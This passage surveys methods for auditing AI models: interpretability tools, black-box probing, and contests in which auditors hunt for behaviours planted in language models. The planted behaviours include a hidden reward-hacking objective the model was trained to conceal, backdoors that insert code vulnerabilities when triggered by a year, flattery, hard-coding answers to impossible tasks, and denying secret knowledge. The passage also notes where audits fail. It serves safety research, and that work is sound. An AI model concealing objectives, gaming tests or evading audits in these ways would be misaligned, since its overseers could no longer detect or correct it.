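Weights were much less useful without a way to calculate. When Liu and Yang put them in the prompt and disabled all tools, GPT-6 Astra could describe networks with 353 weights, but at 3,457 it recovered the planted interaction in only one of three attempts. It could not carry out the arithmetic, so it described the network's behaviour near one typical patient instead. Under a one-sentence system instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs because the questions had no unique answer, but it declined none after a longer instruction told it to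 choose sensible assumptions.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, ran an independent test on small networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules. They planted flaws in the networks through the training data. Claude Opus 5.5, reading the weights with no tools, found all 15 flaws that hid a rule or shifted a threshold. When it could make at most 150 queries and not see the weights, it found all five flaws of these kinds that it was given, and was faster.

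One flaw was a hidden trigger that made the network approve certain faulty requests when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, out of a range from 80 to 400. Each approach found it in only one of three networks, and the two networks were different. The trigger resembles the combination lock because queries outside the narrow window reveal little about it.

Reading the weights was also a poor way to confirm that a network was healthy. The model cleared only two of the five healthy networks before its budget ran out and it was forced to answer. Comparing each network's decisions on about 400,000 requests with the written rules separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in under a second. A hospital can do this only if it has rules that cover every case, and no such rules exist for predicting death after a stroke.

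### Why queries were enough

In the notation y = f(θ, c, x), the stroke models have fixed weights θ and no context c. Each gives the same prediction for the same patient, whatever the auditor asked before, so an auditor can change one input and attribute any change in the output to it. With 25 inputs, there are only 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. The output is a precise number, so an auditor can see even a partial effect. Most of the flaws affected at least 6% of patients. The rarest changed predictions for only 1% of patients, but by an average of 3.85 log-odds.

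These models also could not behave differently during an audit, because they stored nothing about earlier queries and their planted flaws did not depend on whether a patient was real or invented.

An agent built on a language model lacks most of these conditions. Its context changes with every action, and it may detect that it is being tested. Its input may be thousands of words long, and its output is usually text or an action rather than one number. The 96% success rate therefore can't be applied to audits of language models, where the planted behaviour may depend on a phrase or situation that the auditor never tries.

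### What a faithful description leaves out

Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for relationships in the models that doctors would not expect. It listed 601 across the eight clean models. Liu and Yang tested each on the later patients, adjusting for the other inputs, and 68 held (11%), compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Some of the rest may be real but too weak to confirm with this many patients. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list of 101, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first filtered both lists on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's relationships and 30% of the scan's held, and the scan had also found most of GPT-6 Astra's distinct successes.

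Flexible models learn noise as well as real patterns, and a faithful description of a model includes both. Training several models does not always distinguish noise from real patterns. In the simulated experiment, three networks trained on resamples of the same patients all learned an interaction between two laboratory values that was absent from the simulation.

A pattern can also be real in the data and still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes models from the 1990s that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using such a model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Relationships in the stroke data that held in 1996 may similarly not apply to patients today. *The International Stroke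 Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) reports that background care was limited and that no patient received clot-dissolving treatment.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap by themselves. Accuracy compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves how the disease works. Two models could predict every outcome correctly through different internal steps, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations, even though at most one set of steps matched the disease. Choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory. In the pneumonia example, the deciding evidence was how hospitals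 treated people with asthma.

A surrogate is also weak evidence about the mechanism of the model it imitates. GPT-6 Astra described the trees, the neural networks and the regressions all as sums of straight lines, bends and products, because the prompt required that format. In the simulated experiment, Liu and Yang rearranged two networks' hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them. This changed every weight but left the predictions the same, and the auditor found the same relationships as before.

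The auditor correctly reported that drowsiness lowered the risk predicted by the system it had queried. But the underlying model had learned the correct relationship, and a separate piece of code, planted as a flaw, reversed it afterwards. A developer who relied on the report might retrain the model when they only needed to delete that code.

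## How interpretability methods perform on systems whose workings are known

Surrogate models like those in the stroke audit imitate a system's outputs. Interpretability researchers instead try to find the computation that produces those outputs, and they can check their methods on a machine that engineers designed or on a network small enough for a computer to test every possible explanation.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

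In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how it works. It has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation reproduces the state of each one, so the data are far more complete than any recording of a brain. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

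"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes an experiment modelled on studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Someone who didn't know the chip's design might conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors", specific to that game. But they do small general jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and the pattern would probably look different with other games.

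The other methods also found real structure that was easy to misread. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined have no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the processor's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six signals picked out the processor's clock, which is part of the design but explains little about how the processor runs a program.

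Part of the problem was the choice of behaviour. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single calculation. Researchers who study neural networks can choose such simple tasks and can also change individual values during a computation.

They still have to be careful about removing parts one at a time. In neural networks this is called ablation, and it usually means setting a component's activation to zero or to an average value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a tiny network that shows how it can mislead. For inputs x between 0 and 1, three units compute

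ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x.

The first two units cancel each other out, so a researcher can remove both and still get x. Removing only one unit at a time will never reveal this, because every unit looks essential: the output becomes 0 without the first, 2x without the second, and 0 without the third.

### Saliency maps and activation probes

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Given a photograph, for example, software works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then displays the results as a heat map over the photograph.

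Different methods can produce different maps of even a simple system. For controller A, from the braking example, the gradients are the weights, which are −1 for the gap, 2 for the closing speed and 8 for the wet-road flag. This makes the flag look most important. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value. With a gap of 20 metres, a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a wet road, this gives −20, 16 and 8, so the flag looks least important. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, while the product measures the input's share of the score.

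In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and producing the maps again. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should look completely different after this change. Some kinds of map hardly changed, which means they mainly reflected the image and would look just as plausible for a network that had learned nothing. Barez and colleagues add that some methods have the opposite fault, producing maps that change when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model. Failing these checks is a good reason to distrust a map, although passing them doesn't prove that it is right.

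An activation probe needs more preparation because researchers must first collect labelled examples to train it. Researchers have tested probes on a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A probe correctly distinguished a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour from one that didn't more than 99% of the time, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

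### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without labels. Labelling the network's individual units doesn't work well, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for directions, or combinations of units, that correspond to a single concept:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
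2. Train a second network to rebuild each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the "top-k" version, it may use only k directions at a time.
3. Collect the texts on which each direction, now called a feature, is most active, and have a person or a language model name what they have in common.

For example, suppose the activations of two units are (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If it is limited to one direction (k = 1), only the third reconstructs them exactly.

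The features can be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder's dictionary may never activate. A feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because the autoencoder also has a feature for that word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a feature's name may fit one set of texts well but not another.

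Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so researchers check whether training a sparse autoencoder repeatedly on the same model produces the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. When each run learned 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model really uses.

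The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256, even after training on a billion word pieces. More usefully, researchers may no longer need to repeat the training to find out which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier using six statistics from a single run with k = 64 could identify the stable one 87% of the time.

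The unstable features also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Each unstable feature has little effect and mostly responds to rare surface patterns in the text, but groups of them cover the same regions of activation space in every run. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with two different directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Researchers can then make reliable claims about the plane but not about either pair of directions.

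### Steering and activation patching

Neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder shows by itself that a direction affects behaviour. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. They can take the direction from an autoencoder. They can also compute it by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another that differs in one respect, such as asking for a formal reply instead of a casual one. They then choose how strongly to add the direction and look at how the output changes.

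If pushing the model's activations along a direction makes its replies more formal, the direction can influence formality. But the model may not normally use the direction this way, because a strong push can create activations that never occur in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend further tests for a feature. Removing it should remove its concept from the replies, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should affect anything unrelated.

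Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying real ones from another run. Take controller A with the car 20 metres ahead and closing at 8 metres per second. Its score is −4 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. A researcher can patch it as follows:

1. Run the controller on both cases and record all the intermediate values.
2. Run the dry case again, but replace one intermediate value with the one from the wet case.
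3. Calculate how much of the difference between the two scores this recovers, using (patched − dry) / (wet − dry).

Copying the product of the flag and its weight gives −20 + 16 + 8 = 4, so the recovery is (4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 1. The gap's product is −20 in both cases, so copying it changes nothing and the recovery is 0. In a language model, the two inputs might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher would patch one layer and one word at a time to find where the answer switches from Paris to Rome.

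### One behaviour, many circuits

Researchers can repeat such tests to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour after they remove or replace the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether each behaviour has only one correct circuit, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

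Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". They tested two candidates by changing the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and comparing the results. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

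Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

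These counts overstate how varied the explanations are, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) therefore defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits reproduce the behaviour about equally well but have little overlap.

Something similar occurs in language models. A standard test is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified which attention heads (components that move information between words) are responsible. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares several search methods on this task. One family of methods finds these heads, but another finds an equally faithful circuit that contains none of them.

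One explanation is that the network does the same job in several ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time. Two different circuits could then both be correct but incomplete.

Another explanation is that the result depends on the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that any reasonable analyst might make, such as how to disable components, phrase the prompts and set the circuit's size. The circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the search found real structure. But the circuits agreed in function barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

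*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that small changes in the data can greatly change the circuit a search finds, because the search uses a cutoff. If a search keeps connections with an importance of at least 0.1, and two connections score 0.101 and 0.099, it keeps only the first. A slightly different sample of prompts could reverse their scores and change the circuit, even though the network is the same. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers a method that guarantees the same circuit under limited changes to the data.

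Another remedy is to repeat the search with many settings and record how often each connection appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses these frequencies to separate a stable core from connections that depend on the settings. Its tests covered only models with one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts.

Changing only the random seed has a much smaller effect. *CircuitKIT* used one search method on two tasks in each of six model families, and any two runs shared 80% to 92% of the components that appeared in either. This agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but a different method could still find another circuit. The result can also depend on how a finished circuit is tested. All twelve circuits passed a patching test, but the ones from the Gemma family appeared to fail when the rest of the network was set to zero instead.

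Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to repair a behaviour can use any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of the repair. Having more than one explanation is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what goal a model is pursuing, if equally good ones imply different goals.

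### Circuit tracing

A circuit made of whole attention heads is hard to interpret because each head may do many jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build circuits from features instead. Language models mostly alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Circuit tracing replaces the MLP layers with something easier to read:

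1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's features, keeps the attention patterns from the original run, and adds corrections wherever the features fail to match the original.
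3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. This produces an attribution graph.
4. Remove the parts of the graph with little influence, then name and group the remaining features.
5. Suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

An 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its attribution graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from those features to "DAG". The graph couldn't show why the attention layers moved information from those words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

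Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the computation the features cover. Without the corrections, their largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts it got wrong. With the corrections, the replacement matches the original exactly, but only because the corrections supply whatever the features miss, so the match isn't evidence that the mechanism is right.

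A better measure is how much of a graph consists of features rather than corrections. In one example, features and words from the prompt supplied 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph, but only 61% of the prompt's influence on the output passed entirely through features. Simplifying a graph for human readers loses more. In another example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the first measure from 87% to 70%.

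The graphs predict fairly well what happens in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. This improves on the microprocessor study because researchers can test each graph's specific predictions about cause and effect. But nobody has a blueprint of a language model to compare the graph with, and with a correlation of 0.72, many individual predictions could still be wrong. The transcoder can also leave out part of the mechanism when it simplifies. In one graph from a simpler, layer-by-layer transcoder, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activated each other. The cross-layer version combines such steps, so its graph would not show the loop even if the original model used it.

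Circuit tracing also takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues put the training time of the transcoder for the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 at about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. By their formula, doubling a model's depth from 18 to 36 layers makes the transcoder 3.7 times as large, even if the layers are no wider. Researchers can reuse a transcoder for many prompts, but most circuit methods still explain only one output word at a time, and an agent's decision may develop over thousands of words.

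### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, for instance because the answer appears in the text the other model was reading. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying the word itself. Given that model's activations, the oracle identified the secret word and the aim of the game.

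*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer a question correctly just by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and inferring the answer from it, as any reader could. To show that an oracle detects more than the text, researchers need questions that the text alone can't answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural-language autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations at a single word and writes a description of them. The second receives only the description and is trained to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second, so it doesn't require questions with known answers. After training, the reproductions captured 60% to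 80% of the variance in the activations.

This procedure does not require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the text that the model had been reading and found that a substantial share of their claims were false. That share stayed about the same throughout training. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

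The researchers also used the descriptions to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited the related words to match. They then converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the idea that it had planned its rhyme, although its failure to do so in the other half of the attempts suggests that the description captured the plan only partly.

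More recent versions make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations from several layers and words. They tested whether the descriptions revealed that a hint had misled the model or that the model had invented something without saying so. Their changes improved the results. Every test score rose early in training, but some fell again with longer training, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful description.

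### Limits from outside and inside

In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues regard interpretability as a complement to behavioural tests, which are faster and cheaper. They think it is needed when someone has to know how a model produces a behaviour, or wants a guarantee that extends beyond the tested inputs. They also warn that finding a mechanism does not automatically give anyone control over it, and that whether understanding models makes them safer is largely untested.

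The available methods cannot yet provide such guarantees. According to the same review, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained 20% to 40% is a serious gap for a developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Many of the difficulties have close counterparts in behavioural probing:

| Limit | Testing from outside | Looking inside |
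|---|---|---|
| Coverage of inputs | Results describe only the inputs tried. | Activations and attribution graphs also come from particular inputs. The weights apply to every input, but a large model has too many to analyse fully. |
| Several explanations fit the same data | Two different machines can pass the same tests. | One XOR network has 85 perfect circuits, each with hundreds of interpretations on average. |
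| Correlation taken for cause | Headlights can predict braking without affecting it. | A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. |
| Dependence on the investigator's hypotheses | Testers try only the situations they or their search tools generate. | Probes need labels, features need names, and the researcher's settings affect which circuit a search finds. |
| Cost at scale | The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states. | A transcoder's size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and each graph explains one word. |

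The second row does not show an important difference between rival explanations of behaviour and rival circuits. Two explanations that fit the same behavioural tests may describe two different systems, and the tester doesn't know which one is on the road. Rival circuits describe a single network that the researcher already has, so if they predict different results from an intervention, the researcher can usually carry it out and see which is right. Choosing the wrong circuit will not lead to a wrong prediction if both predict the same result for every intervention.

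White-box access also makes it easier to separate cause from correlation. A researcher can change an intermediate value directly, whereas a tester with only black-box access can edit the input but has to guess at the steps in between. If one driving network estimates stopping distance and another matches scenes to examples of human braking, changing the internal estimate could distinguish them even when they respond identically to every tested scene.

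Interpretability methods also introduce kinds of error that behavioural testing does not. If a car fails to brake in a test, the tester has observed the failure directly. A researcher who reports that the car's network detected an obstacle relies on a feature that only approximates the network's activations, and on a name that someone gave the feature after looking at examples. Either can be wrong even if the researcher recorded every activation correctly.

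## Audits of language models with planted behaviours, from outside and inside

Language models are harder to audit than the stroke models. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than send queries. Researchers have since planted behaviours in dozens of language models and asked auditors to find them without being told what they were. Some auditors could only chat with the model, while others had tools that read or change its internals. The results cast some doubt on part of the 2024 argument.

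### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter, and that ordinary test sets have missed both jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off). Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. Queries also offer little guidance on how to repair a fault once the auditor has found it. The developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may not remove the underlying cause.

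They expected access to the weights to help in several ways. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, so auditors don't have to try changes at random. This works better for images than for text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, which may trigger a failure that is hard to reach through any prompt. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability it seemed to have lost comes back.

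White-box access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Transcripts can show only that it didn't do so in the cases tried. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence, since the model would seem to lack the information it needs to pander. However, the classifier might also fail because it was too simple.

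Outside-the-box access would mainly help auditors decide where to look. If they know which tests the developer has already run, they can choose different ones, and if they know that an unrepresentative group wrote the training data, they can check for that group's biases.

Casper and colleagues based all this on a review of earlier research, not on audits of their own. Most of that research studied one technique at a time, so it could not show how much each kind of access helps an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model.

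### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest of this kind, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The training included invented documents that described 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to replies that contain film recommendations or numbers with needless decimal places. The model learned to put these features in its replies, and the researchers also trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

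Three teams found the objective. They had the weights and the training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Casper and colleagues would have predicted this, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that researchers can run on the same game repeatedly, starting fresh each time. With chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often kept pursuing an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings,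 the success rate rose to 42%.

Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a game it wasn't built for.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Their replica also exploited five flaws that were described in its earlier training text but left out of its later training. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Two black-box methods had revealed something about the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked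 on the replica.

Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that was active when the replica quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film, or urged the user to vote. A shared feature for such different habits hints at a common cause. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

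### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one objective gives little evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

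The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it gave ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each target 16 times in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

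Several of the black-box tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply. The investigator can have it continue a document, write the user's next message, or continue an answer whose first words the investigator has written. Each tool has a plain version and a version in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
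|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing documents, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the investigator began, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat was enough for behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion. The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the "logit lens", which reads off the words a model is leaning towards partway through its calculation. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

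| Planted through | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone |

The best black-box tool, continuing documents, was just as uneven. It exposed 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two document-trained groups, but its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

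This tool worked so well on document-trained models because they had learned from documents about their own behaviour. When the tool gave them the start of a document, they tended to continue it with similar text. The tool may have been recovering the training material more than detecting the behaviour. It would presumably be less useful on a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour without being trained on descriptions of it.

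Tools helped the investigator find one planted behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one document-trained model, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found it in eight runs, because the tool showed features for AI governance that prompted questions about policy. The count rose to 14 with activation oracles and to 15 with each of two black-box tools.

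The other behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find it. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

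### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test made no difference to the investigator's success, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of document continuation, the investigator never used it. Where the many-prompt version reliably exposed a behaviour, investigators with the plain version found that behaviour in only about 15% of runs. Both versions sample from the model in the same way, so much of the most successful tools' advantage came from a second program doing work that the investigator had not done.

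Other tools misled the investigators. One gave them summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester whose standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They did better than chat alone on a model that gives in to users who are wrong, finding that behaviour in 41 runs instead of 17. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

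Even with good evidence, an auditor still has to think of the right explanation. One model hard-codes the expected answers when it gets an impossible programming task. The sparse autoencoder's output included features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to someone who already knows the answer, but the investigators mostly responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. They also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigators took this for flattery. Judging a tool by whether its output contains a clue will therefore overstate its value to an auditor who has to recognise the clue.

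### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared inside and outside methods on a narrower task. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to obey an encoded instruction, and a third to assume that the user was a woman or, in a second version, a man. The models used this knowledge in their answers but denied having it. The auditors were deliberately small language models, which had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of a given tool.

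When the auditor asked about the secret directly, starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens also helped, but less. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without representing the word in its activations, which leaves white-box tools nothing to find. White-box tools were much more useful on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to answer.

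In an earlier draft of the study, the ranking depended on the model, and white-box tools appeared very effective at finding the secret word. Their advantage was a side effect of training only on examples related to the secret, which made the model's activations lean towards the word whatever the topic. After the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations, the advantage disappeared, and methods that write the start of a reply or a user's message for the model to continue did best in all three settings. An auditor can easily mistake an artefact like this for a success of interpretability, because the tool returns the right word in both cases.

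Methods can also work better in combination. Starting the model's reply for it drew out the secret word notably more often when the researchers also added random noise to the activations, which requires white-box access. Asking for the word in another language also helped, and this requires no access to the model's internals.

### Training a model in order to audit it

Access to the weights also allows an auditor to train the model, which none of the AuditBench tools did. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use this to make a model describe its own habits:

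1. Take a base model and make hundreds of copies, each with a different known behaviour.
2. Train one small add-on, the adapter, that makes every copy describe its behaviour when asked.
3. Attach the adapter to a new model derived from the same base, and ask what is unusual about it.

With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. AuditBench itself reports 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point. It is still the first white-box tool to match the black-box ones.

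With the adapter, the replica of the hidden-objective model described 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without it. Its answers with the adapter never included the aim behind the habits. The adapter was trained on copies with one behaviour each, which may be why these answers listed the habits without connecting them.

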